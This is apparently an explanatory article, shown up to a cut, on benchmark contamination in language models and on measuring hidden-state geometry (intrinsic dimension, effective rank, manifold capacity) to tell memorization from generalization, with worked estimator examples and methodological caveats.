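# Representation geometry as a signal of memorization versus generalization in evaluations

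## What contamination does to a test score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Developers and buyers use these scores to judge what a model can do, which only works if the questions are new to the model. Most benchmarks are on the public web, as is much of the text that language models train on, so test items often end up in the training data. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Most checks for it examine the model's output. Some researchers instead study the vectors of numbers that the model computes while processing a question, to see whether their geometry (how many dimensions they fill, how far apart they lie) differs between a question from the training data and one that the model has to work out.

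Two models with nearly the same average benchmark score differed widely in how much of one test they could reproduce. Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base averages 79.86 over 20 benchmarks and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base averages 80.01. Both are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and made it keep writing after its answer. Sometimes it continued with another question from the same test and the official answer, although neither was in the prompt. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Hy3 reproduced 11 problems with their reference solutions (6.7%) and MiMo reproduced 121 (73.8%), including one with the original's misspelling "examble".

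Qin and colleagues then marked every reproduced problem wrong. Hy3's HumanEval score fell from 88.72 to 82.62 and MiMo's from 98.78 to 25.76. The 25.76 is a lower bound on MiMo's real programming ability, since it could surely solve some of those 121 problems unaided. The 98.78 is presumably an upper bound, which leaves a range of 73 points.

The score cannot narrow the range. Each item is marked right or wrong, and a recited solution gets the same mark as a worked-out one. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. MiMo recited, but another contaminated model might not, so a probe that finds no recitation does not prove that the training data were clean. An internal signal, if there is a reliable one, could be checked item by item, without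 access to the training data and without any recitation. Checking it would require the model's weights, which outsiders have only for open models.

### Memorization, generalization and what lies between

Memorization means storing particular training examples, so that the model does better on them than its general knowledge would allow. Generalization means using regularities learned from other data to answer unseen items correctly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in terms of information, defining memorization as what a model contains about its specific dataset and generalization as what it contains about the process that generates such data.

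The hard part of the first definition is "than its general knowledge would allow". Zhang and colleagues made it exact in 2023 under the name counterfactual memorization. For a training example $x$,

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[L(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[L(A(S'), x)]$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the data with and without $x$, and $L$ measures how well the resulting model does on $x$. In words: train many models with the example and many without it, and take the difference. If both groups get $x$ right, its memorization is near zero, even though half of the models trained on it. The price is absurd for a large model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, computed it for 50 text sequences on a small GPT-2, and needed 50 extra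 training runs per random seed.

Benchmark designers also rarely want to reward rote pattern matching, a shallow kind of generalization in which a model fits an item to a familiar template without working through its particulars. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with grade-school arithmetic. A model that has seen three problems may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the 10,001st by something like muscle memory. This is generalization rather than memorization because the weights contain no copy of that problem, but the correct answer is poor evidence of reasoning.

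Even the line between recall and prediction is hard to find in practice. Suppose a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", and that exact sentence is in its training data. The model may have stored the sentence, or it may produce "John Doe" because that is the usual placeholder name. Tiwari and colleagues separate the two cases with Bayes' rule. For a prefix $p$ and a continuation $s$,

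$$P(s \mid p) = \frac{P(p \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(p)}$$

so the model can assign $s$ a high probability either because $s$ is common everywhere or because it belongs to this prefix in particular. Their test compares the probability of $s$ after its own prefix with its average probability after randomly drawn prefixes. On the largest OPT and Llama models they tried, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria labelled as memorized failed it, and looked like ordinary common text.

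In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half it could reproduce from the first. They then removed every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When they also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%, which suggests that near-copies and fragments explain most of the 40%. Some of the remaining cases were plain prediction, such as continuing a count. So a model can complete a text perfectly without having trained on an exact copy, and when a search finds no exact copy, the model may still have relied on near-copies instead of generalizing.

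### Storing an item and profiting from it

A model can also store a test item and gain nothing from it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, separated the two with an experiment on BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words. They mixed Wikipedia text with labelled examples from a classification task, including half of the test set, and trained BERT on the mixture. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it further, on a small dataset) for the task itself. They took two measurements:

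- "mem" is the gap between the seen and the unseen half of the test set when the model, before fine-tuning, has to fill in the masked label.
- "expl", for exploitation, is the gap between the two halves in task accuracy after fine-tuning.

With 200 copies of the data for SST-5, a five-level sentiment test on film reviews, mem reached 60% and expl almost 40%. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, mem was 15% and expl under 1%, so the stored labels barely raised the score. But when the contaminated data came early in training, expl rose as high as 17% and exceeded mem. A low mem therefore does not rule out an inflated score.

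The same pattern appears in newer work on models that write out their answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. A single copy pushed most models' prediction error on the test text below the lowest level that any amount of clean training was projected to reach. Yet scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped only at around 100.

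This matters for any internal detector. Hidden states might well carry a trace of storage, and a detector might find it, in a model whose score is perfectly fair. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, ran into a small case of this with Phi-3-mini on ARC, a set of school science questions. The model was more confident on the published wording than on fresh rewordings, but its accuracy on the two was practically the same. (The confidence result would not survive a correction for the ten comparisons they made.)

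### Kinds of contamination

Leaked test items are the simplest case of contamination. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the precaution each one defeats. The usual definition covers only the direct type.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Is "was this item seen?" the right question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, copied, translated or paraphrased | A test question in a web crawl | Yes, if rewordings count as the item |
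| Derivative | The source material behind the item | Published case reports behind a private genomics test | No |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | A gene discovery that the model is supposed to predict | No |
| Distributional | The template | New word problems of a very familiar form | No |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | An agent that finds the solutions online | No |

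Contamination counts as direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, so paraphrased items are included. Privacy would not have prevented the other four types, which can be present even if the model never saw the test item. For derivative contamination, evaluators have to ask whether the model knows the source and whether knowing it is cheating. A test of medical knowledge should reward a model for having learned from case reports, while a test of inference from new evidence should not. For temporal contamination, evaluators need to check the dates, and for acquired contamination, the log of the run. For a familiar template, the informative check is whether the score holds up when someone changes the names and numbers.

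The template case is hard for detectors, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* how it can arise from leaked material. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose the same task as a test item in other words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. This 100% rate is less alarming than it sounds, since one of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, which any large body of code will contain. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, whose items the model had not been trained on in any form. Accuracy on a related detective-puzzle benchmark did not change, but this comparison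 is weak because Olmo 3 scores near chance on it. Even a perfect membership detector would flag none of the items in the second half of MuSR, although the score on them is inflated.

### Higher scores, mostly the same ranking

Xiao and Cheng (2026) conclude in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* that contamination matters little to someone who only wants to know which model is better. They reanalysed item-by-item results that another team had released in 2024. The results cover 47 public models and 74 versions of Llama-2-7B that the team had fine-tuned under known conditions, most of them on leaked test items. Each model was tested on four benchmarks (ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU), both in their original wording and in paraphrase. A model that has memorized the wording should do better on the original, while one that has the skill should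 do equally well on both. Paraphrasing can make items harder for all models, by about 21 points on HellaSwag, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap that an uncontaminated model shows.

The method worked fairly well on the deliberately contaminated models. Leaking the test set produced a corrected gap of 18.7 percentage points, and training only on the legitimate training split produced −1.2, though that control used only two models. For the 47 public models, rankings on the original items and on paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation between rankings on the original items and on newly written ones was 0.972. Both comparisons showed an advantage on the published items in 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when half of the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points.

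The finding about rankings looks solid for these models, which date from around 2024 or earlier. The evidence for score inflation comes from the deliberately contaminated models and earlier literature. Among the public models, the method detects only differences in contamination, so it cannot distinguish a set of equally contaminated models from a set of clean ones.

Comparing scores on original and paraphrased problems can also understate the effect of contamination. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 100 leaked GSM8K problems each. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so the comparison would miss about 76% of the gain (interval 50% to 113%). Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite in much smaller models, whose scores fell to the baseline when the problems were reworded, probably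 because those models lacked the mathematical ability to connect the stored solution to a new wording.

Contamination can affect some models more than others. In the audit by Qin and colleagues, a fourth model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, led with an average of 85.17 but fell to last place, at 68.55, once leaked items earned no credit. Hy3 and MiMo also swapped places, at 78.55 and 75.03. Giving no credit is a harsh rule, but Xiao and Cheng would expect a ranking to change when leaks are this uneven. Even if the ranking stays the same, contamination is a problem for anyone who cares about the level of a score, for instance whether a model passes some threshold.

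### Hidden states, and how to grade a detector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each assigned a number. It starts with one vector per token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them based on the other tokens. The hidden state is the model's vector for a token at a given layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers also call it the residual stream. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 50-token question produces 1,600 vectors, one for each token after each layer.

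A geometric measure describes a point cloud, which is a set of hidden-state vectors. The cloud might contain the vectors for all the tokens of a single question at layer 20, or for the last token of every question in a benchmark. A result about one of these clouds may not hold for the other.

Membership inference is the task of deciding, from a model's behaviour or internal states, whether an item was in its training data. Researchers test a detector on members (items that were in the training data) and non-members (items that were not). If a detector gives four members the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five non-members the scores 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the member has the higher score in 15 of the 20 possible pairs of one member and one non-member. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random member above a random non-member, which here is 15/20, or 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and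 a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

Flagging items also requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 6, this detector correctly flags three of the four members and wrongly flags one of the five non-members. Its false positive rate, the share of non-members it flags, is therefore 20%. Raising the cut-off to 9 lowers that rate to zero, but the detector then flags only one member.

A detector with an AUC of 0.75 may be close to useless on a real benchmark. If 40 of 1,000 items leaked and the cut-off stays at 6, then at the same rates the detector flags 30 leaked items and 192 clean ones, so about six in seven flags are wrong.

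## How the shape of hidden states is measured

To turn hidden states into a detector score, a researcher chooses a set of vectors, called a point cloud, and a formula that describes its shape. The choice of cloud can decide the result. For example, a benchmark might contain 1,000 arithmetic word problems that all follow one template. The tokens within each problem differ a good deal, so their vectors spread in many directions. But if each problem contributes only one vector, the 1,000 vectors may differ mainly because the numbers in the problems differ, and their cloud will then have a low dimension.

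### Which points go into the cloud

| Point cloud | What one point stands for | What a low dimension means |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of one text | A token | The text is repetitive or formulaic, as the model represents it |
| Tokens from a whole dataset | A token in its context | The model represents this kind of text with few kinds of variation |
| One vector per test item | An item | The model represents the items as differing in few ways |
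| Neighbours of one item | A similar item | Around this item, the vectors vary in few directions |
| Items of one class | An item with a given label | The vectors keep few of the differences within the class |

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, measured the intrinsic dimension of each text from the vectors of its tokens. A passage of privacy-policy boilerplate had a dimension of 2.08, and a description of a lakeside town with hippos and crocodiles had 9.07. Arnold was studying which texts the GPT-Neo models had memorized but took the vectors from BERT, so the dimensions describe the texts as BERT represents them and cannot reflect GPT-Neo's training data.

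Researchers who want one vector per item usually take the last token's. In models that process text from left to right, only that vector can draw on the whole text, and the model predicts the next token from it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses last-token vectors from 15,000 web texts. *Less is More* (2025) instead pools 60,000 tokens from 7,000 text sequences across a dataset and measures a separate dimension for the neighbourhood of each token.

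Measuring the local dimension around a single test item requires neighbouring items, which have to come from a reference set. Changing the reference set changes the neighbours and possibly the measured dimension.

Intrinsic dimension is a property of the surface that the points are assumed to come from, not of the finite set of points itself. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sufficiently twisted curve can pass through any finite set of points, so every dataset fits on something one-dimensional. Estimators infer the surface's dimension from the spacing of the points, assuming that the surface is smooth and that the points cover it fairly evenly at short range.

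### The Levina–Bickel estimator

If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours found. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in $d$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^d$, so the growth rate gives the dimension. In 2004, Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel based a maximum-likelihood estimator on this relationship, which picks the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable.

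Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the distances from a point $x$ to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on. If the density of points is nearly constant around $x$, neighbours turn up at distance $r$ at the rate

$$\lambda(r) = c\,d\,r^{d-1}$$

where $c$ combines the density, the number of points and the volume of a $d$-dimensional unit ball. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives the log-likelihood for a Poisson process, the standard model of points that fall independently at a given rate. For $m$ neighbours within radius $R$ it is

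$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \lambda(r_j) - \int_0^R \lambda(r)\,dr = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\log c + \log d + (d-1)\log r_j\big] - cR^d$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $cR^d = m$, so the expected number of neighbours equals the observed number. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$\frac{m}{d} + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log r_j - cR^d\log R = 0$$

and after substituting $m$ for $cR^d$, what remains is $m/d = \sum_j \log(R/r_j)$. The unknown density has dropped out. In practice $R$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which leaves $k-1$ neighbours inside:

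$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

Putting $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ in the numerator removes the bias in large samples, and the variance is then $d^2/(k-3)$. This makes the estimate for a single test item very noisy. With a true dimension of 10 and 20 neighbours, the standard deviation is about 2.4, so estimates of 8 and 12 for two items are no evidence that their true dimensions differ. Using 100 neighbours would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.0, but the added neighbours are further from the item, where the surface may curve or the density may change.

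To get one number for a whole cloud, a researcher averages the estimates from all its points. Levina and Bickel used the ordinary mean. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later noted that maximum likelihood gives the harmonic mean (invert the estimates, average them, invert back). For two points with estimates of 5 and 20, the ordinary mean is 12.5 and the harmonic mean is 8. Binnie and colleagues found that the harmonic mean was much better with small neighbourhoods. Two papers that report a "Levina–Bickel dimension" may therefore have used different means.

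### TwoNN

TwoNN, the estimator that both Arnold and *Less is More* use, needs only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. Imagine inflating a ball around a point until it touches the first neighbour, at distance $r_1$, and then further until it touches the second, at $r_2$. The two stages sweep out the volumes

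$$v_1 = \omega_d\, r_1^d, \qquad v_2 = \omega_d\,(r_2^d - r_1^d)$$

where $\omega_d$ is the volume of the unit ball. At constant density, these volumes behave like waiting times between random events: both follow the same exponential distribution, independently of each other. The chance that $v_2/v_1$ exceeds $t$ is then $1/(1+t)$, whatever the density. Write $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Since $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$,

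$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than 1.41 times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions the median ratio is only 1.07, and it approaches 1 as the dimension increases.

It follows that $\log\mu$ has a mean of $1/d$, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}$$

For four points with ratios 1.2, 1.5, 1.3 and 2.0, the logarithms are 0.182, 0.405, 0.262 and 0.693. They add up to 1.543, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.543, or about 2.6. This is also the harmonic mean of the Levina–Bickel estimates for $k=2$.

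Four points are too few for a precise estimate. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) gives an unbiased version with $n-1$ in the numerator and a formula for the confidence interval. For the same ratios, the unbiased estimate is 1.9 and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.7. With larger samples the two versions agree, and the 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus $2/\sqrt{n}$ of its value, which is 28% for 50 points, 16% for 150 and 3% for 5,000.

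Large ratios also strongly affect the estimate. The ratio of 2.0 supplies 45% of the sum above. Facco and colleagues originally estimated $d$ by fitting a straight line to the sorted ratios, and left the largest tenth out of the fit. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, the fit gave 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth. On a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it gave 2.01 either way.

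*Less is More* makes TwoNN local by applying it to the 128 nearest neighbours of each token and then averaging over tokens.

### Effective rank, participation ratio and spectral decay

Another family of measures ignores neighbours and counts the directions in which the cloud as a whole varies. It starts from the covariance matrix of the vectors, after subtracting their mean. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of this matrix are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, and $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ is the share of variance on axis $i$. The two common counts are

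$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

If three eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 3. For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 36/18, or 2. Their shares of the total are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the entropy of these shares is 0.868, and the effective rank is $e^{0.868}$, or about 2.4. The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, because squaring gives the dominant axes more weight.

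Li and colleagues also measure how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. They fit a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, and report the decay rate $\alpha$. Unlike the other measures, $\alpha$ is higher when the variance is concentrated on fewer axes.

The two kinds of measure can differ on the same data, so neither can replace the other. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, since one angle locates each of them, but a participation ratio of 2. The participation ratio can also be the lower of the two. A cloud in 50 dimensions with a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along each of the other 49 has a participation ratio of 2.2, but a nearest-neighbour estimator would give an intrinsic dimension near 50 with enough points. A study finding that memorization lowers effective rank therefore does not necessarily conflict with one finding that it raises intrinsic dimension.

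Spread is separate from the dimensions above, since shrinking a cloud of points to a tenth of its size changes its spread but none of those dimensions. It is usually measured as the average distance or cosine similarity between pairs of points. Some detectors keep the whole table of pairwise similarities, known as a kernel matrix, instead of averaging it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They had 15 language models write metaphors about twelve topics and turned each response into a vector with a separate embedding model. Responses about time were among the most tightly packed, but they ranked second most diverse by effective rank and most diverse by participation ratio. About 80% of them compared time to a river, and the small differences that remained pointed in many directions. A report of "manifold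 compression" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether spread or dimension fell.

### Persistent-homology dimension and manifold capacity

Persistent homology tracks how a cloud's pieces join up as the distance at which points count as connected grows. For the simplest version, the lengths at which pieces merge are the edges of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links all the points. Along a line segment, adding points barely lengthens this tree. In a square, its length grows like $\sqrt n$, and in $d$ dimensions like $n^{1-1/d}$. A researcher therefore computes the tree for subsamples of different sizes, plots log length against log $n$, and converts the slope $m$ into a dimension:

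$$\hat d = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

The method does about as well as the others on clean, low-dimensional data, but small errors in the slope cause larger errors in the estimated dimension as the dimension rises. For example, a slope of 0.90 gives 10 dimensions, while 0.92 gives 12.5.

Manifold capacity applies to points with class labels. Chung (2017) developed the theory in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, a thesis on how brains and artificial networks recognize objects. In this theory, each of $P$ classes in an $N$-dimensional space is randomly marked plus or minus. As $P/N$ increases, a flat boundary separating the plus classes from the minus classes goes from almost always existing to almost never existing. Capacity is the ratio $P/N$ at which this change happens.

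If every class is a single point, the capacity is 2. Real classes are clouds of points, and the boundary must keep each cloud entirely on one side, which lowers the capacity. In Chung's theory, the reduction depends on a class's effective radius (how far it spreads around its centre) and its effective dimension. If the radius is very large, the boundary must run parallel to every direction in which any class varies. Each class of dimension $D$ then uses up $D$ of the $N$ available directions, so the capacity falls to just under $1/D$.

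The basic theory assumes that the classes are placed at random. Chung extended it to correlated classes, whose centres share directions. This correlation usually makes the classes harder to separate under arbitrary labels. Capacity can therefore rise because the classes became smaller, flatter, or less correlated in their centres. A study that reports only capacity doesn't show which of these happened.

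### Sample size and text length

Most estimators are accurate up to about six dimensions and underestimate beyond that. Binnie and colleagues tested them on artificial surfaces of known dimension, using 625 to 5,000 points. When the dimension was low, TwoNN and persistent-homology dimension were often accurate with 625 or 1,250 points, while Levina–Bickel needed 2,500 or more. No estimator was consistently accurate on the strongly curved surfaces. Estimates for language models tend to fall near the six-dimension limit. In *Less is More*, the median estimated dimension for tokens in the last layer of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, is about 7.

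Effective rank and participation ratio have a hard ceiling, because $n$ points span at most $n-1$ directions. The 164 problems of HumanEval cannot have an effective rank above 163, even with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The bias starts well below the ceiling. For a round Gaussian cloud whose true participation ratio is $D$, a sample of $n$ points gives roughly

$$\frac{1}{1/D + 1/n}$$

If the true value is 100, the estimate is about 62 for a test set of 164 items and about 91 for one of 1,000. A reader comparing these estimates might conclude that the hidden states for the smaller benchmark are more compressed, when the only difference is the number of items.

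When the points are the tokens of one text, the text's length is the sample size. Arnold cut every passage to 150 tokens for this reason, but did not measure how much the estimate changes with length. By the formula for TwoNN, chance alone gives the estimate for a 150-token text an interval of about 16% either way. The formula assumes independent points, which neighbouring words are not. Li and colleagues, who used one vector per text, report that their trends during training were stable across text lengths and sample sizes. This supports the trends within one model, but does not make values comparable between sets of short and long texts.

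Repeated vectors are another problem for token clouds. If a point has an exact copy, $r_1$ is zero and the point's ratio is undefined, so *Less is More* removes duplicates first. Duplicates are common in benchmarks because, in a model that reads from left to right, a standard instruction at the start of each prompt produces the same vectors for every item.

### Neighbourhood scale and noise

The choice of neighbourhood size $k$ is a trade-off. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) explains that a small neighbourhood gives a noisy estimate, while a large one introduces bias from curvature, changes in density and edges. This bias can be positive or negative. Binnie and colleagues sampled 2,500 points from each of two curved surfaces of dimension 6. As $k$ grew, the Levina–Bickel estimate settled below 6 on one surface and above 6 on the other.

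Some estimators have further settings that matter even more. Local principal component analysis counts the large eigenvalues in each neighbourhood, so it needs a threshold for "large". On 5,000 points from a 20-dimensional Gaussian, eight published rules for setting this threshold, each with its default settings, gave dimension estimates ranging from 1.0 to 20.0.

Noise has a large effect on dimension estimates at short distances. Hidden states vary strongly in some directions and slightly in many others, and if the points are dense enough, nearest neighbours differ mainly in the directions of slight variation. Denti and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 points on a noisy spiral. One variable generates the spiral, so its true dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99, with a confidence interval of 2.91 to 3.08 that excludes the true value. Their estimator, Gride, compares more distant neighbours.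 It gave 2.70 with the 100th and 200th neighbours, and 1.00 with the 750th and 1,500th.

A simpler remedy is to thin out the data so that the nearest neighbours are further apart. Facco and colleagues recommend computing TwoNN on subsamples of many sizes and looking for a range over which the estimate stays flat (a plateau). For 1,032 images of a handwritten "2", they found a plateau at 13.4 with subsamples of 300 to 500 images. The full set gave a higher estimate, which they attributed to noise. However, thinning makes the estimate less precise. On the spiral, keeping one point in a thousand gave an estimate of 1.7 with an interval from 0.7 to 4.4. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that selects the neighbourhood size from the data.

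Sample size affects the scale at which dimension is estimated. Points in a larger test set have closer neighbours, so the estimator picks up finer variation and may give a higher dimension than it would for a smaller but otherwise similar set.

### Large coordinates, pooling and layer

Transformers often have a few coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest, and these can dominate the counts of directions. For example, 100 independent coordinates with a variance of 1 each have a participation ratio and an effective rank of 100. If the variance of one coordinate rises to 100, the participation ratio drops to 3.9 and the effective rank to about 20, although the other 99 coordinates have not changed. If the large coordinate is constant, subtracting the mean removes it, but cosine similarities computed without that step will be much too high. Two unrelated vectors with 100 ordinary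 coordinates and a shared one fixed at 30 have a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance solves this problem but also magnifies coordinates that contain mostly noise. A careful study would report results with and without rescaling. Neither *Less is More* nor the work by Li and colleagues describes such a comparison.

Pooling reduces a text to one vector. The main alternative to using the last token's vector is averaging the vectors of all tokens. Averages over more tokens vary less. If tokens were independent, doubling the length of every text would shrink the spread of the cloud by about 30%. Last-token vectors avoid this, but they depend heavily on what the last token is. If one test set ends every item with "Answer:" and another ends with a question mark or a list of options, the clouds may differ for that reason alone.

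The choice of layer also matters, though how much depends on the research question. In *Less is More*, fine-tuning a model on a dataset lowered the local dimension of that dataset's tokens at every layer, most clearly in the middle and last layers. Li and colleagues also found similar trends over training in the intermediate and final layers.

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a much less uniform pattern in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, which used reinforcement learning to train a web-browsing agent with 4 billion parameters. At a moderate learning rate, the agent's success rate fell by 15 percentage points, and the effective rank of its late layers collapsed. The rank of earlier layers did not, so measuring only an early layer would have missed the change. At a higher learning rate, success fell to zero but late-layer rank stayed at or above its original level. In a version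 with 8 billion parameters, rank no longer tracked success. Effective rank is therefore not a reliable proxy for ability, even when measured in the late layers.

### Published robustness checks

Of the language-model studies here, *Less is More* has the most detailed checks. These checks use RoBERTa's last layer, mostly on a collection of dialogues.

| What varied | Range | Effect on the mean local dimension |
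|---|---|---|
| Text sequences sampled | 2,000 to 16,000 | Settles as the number grows; similar for training, validation and test portions |
| Tokens sampled | 10,000 to 100,000 | Stabilizes quickly |
| Noise added to each coordinate | Standard deviation 0.001 to 0.01 | Small at low noise; a shift of more than 1 at 0.01 |
| Hiding the token from the model | Hidden or visible | Similar, with a median near 7 in both cases |

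These checks support comparisons within one model at similar settings. They provide little evidence about a benchmark of a few hundred items with one vector each, since even their smallest token sample had 10,000 points. *Less is More* also warns against comparing values between architectures, since the absolute values depend on the sampling and the neighbourhood size.

### Comparing two test sets

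Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a suspect benchmark has an unusually low dimension compared with a clean one. Both measurements have to use the same model, layer, pooling rule and estimator, with the same settings. Beyond that, the auditor should:

- draw equal numbers of items from both sets, many times over, instead of using each set whole
- match the distribution of text lengths, and cut texts to equal length if the cloud is made of tokens
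- use one prompt format, with the same final token
- remove duplicates and rescale coordinates in the same way
- repeat the comparison at several neighbourhood sizes, because a difference that appears at only one may be noise.

Two sets of items can differ in estimated dimension by chance alone. For two clean sets of 164 items, each with a true dimension of 10, the TwoNN estimates would differ by more than 2.2 about one time in twenty. To check whether chance could explain an observed difference, the auditor can pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times, and count how often the halves differ by at least as much as the real sets do. Each split should keep all the tokens from an item together. Tokens from the same problem are not independent, and treating thousands of them as separate samples makes the error bars far too small.

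The two sets still differ in subject, difficulty and style, and these differences can change the geometry as easily as contamination can. One way to avoid this problem is to keep the texts fixed and change the model. *Less is More* runs identical tokens through a model before and after fine-tuning, so each vector has an exact counterpart and the texts cannot explain a shift. A contamination audit using this method would need a copy of the model from before it was trained on the test, which outsiders seldom have.

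## Theoretical arguments linking dimension to memorization

Suppose an auditor carefully matches two test sets and the suspect set still has the lower dimension. This is evidence of memorization only if memorization should lower the dimension, and theorists disagree about whether it should. One argument implies that generalization should lower the dimension of hidden states, because a rule is simpler than a list of cases. In a prominent theory of memorization in image generators, however, low dimension is a sign that an item has been memorized.

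### Rules, lists and compression

The argument about rules comes from information theory. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, write the length in bits of a dataset $D$, described with the help of a model $M$, as

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the length of whatever the model fails to predict. Suppose $D$ labels 1,000 whole numbers as odd or even. A list of the labels takes 1,000 bits. The rule "check the last digit" takes far fewer and predicts every label, so the second term is zero. If coin flips decide the labels, no rule helps, and the learner has to store all 1,000 bits.

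Something similar happens in a network's weights. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) restricts training to a random subspace of the weights and finds the smallest subspace in which the network still learns its task. On images of handwritten digits with shuffled labels, the network needed about 3.8 adjustable numbers per label to memorize the labels at 90% accuracy. It needed fewer per label as the training set grew, so networks may reuse some of what they learn from one example to memorize others, even when the labels have no pattern.

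These are degrees of freedom in the weights, so a prediction about hidden states needs a further step. A network that applies the odd/even rule can discard everything about a number except its last digit. A network that looks up stored labels has to keep the numbers distinct until the lookup, so its hidden states before that point should span more dimensions.

This step is weaker than it looks, because a thousand items can occupy a thousand distinct positions on a single line, given enough bits to encode each position. They need more dimensions only if the next layer has to separate them with a flat boundary. By the capacity result in Chung's theory, separating randomly placed points with random plus and minus labels takes about one dimension for every two points, or 500 for 1,000 items. But the earlier layers of a trained network can move all the plus items to one place and all the minus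 items to another, after which one dimension is enough.

Compression also doesn't show which pattern a model has found. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler's laws with a stenographer's shorthand. Either could shorten Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, but only Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month. Likewise, a model could represent a benchmark compactly because it has learned the benchmark's format.

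### Memorized items can collapse to a point

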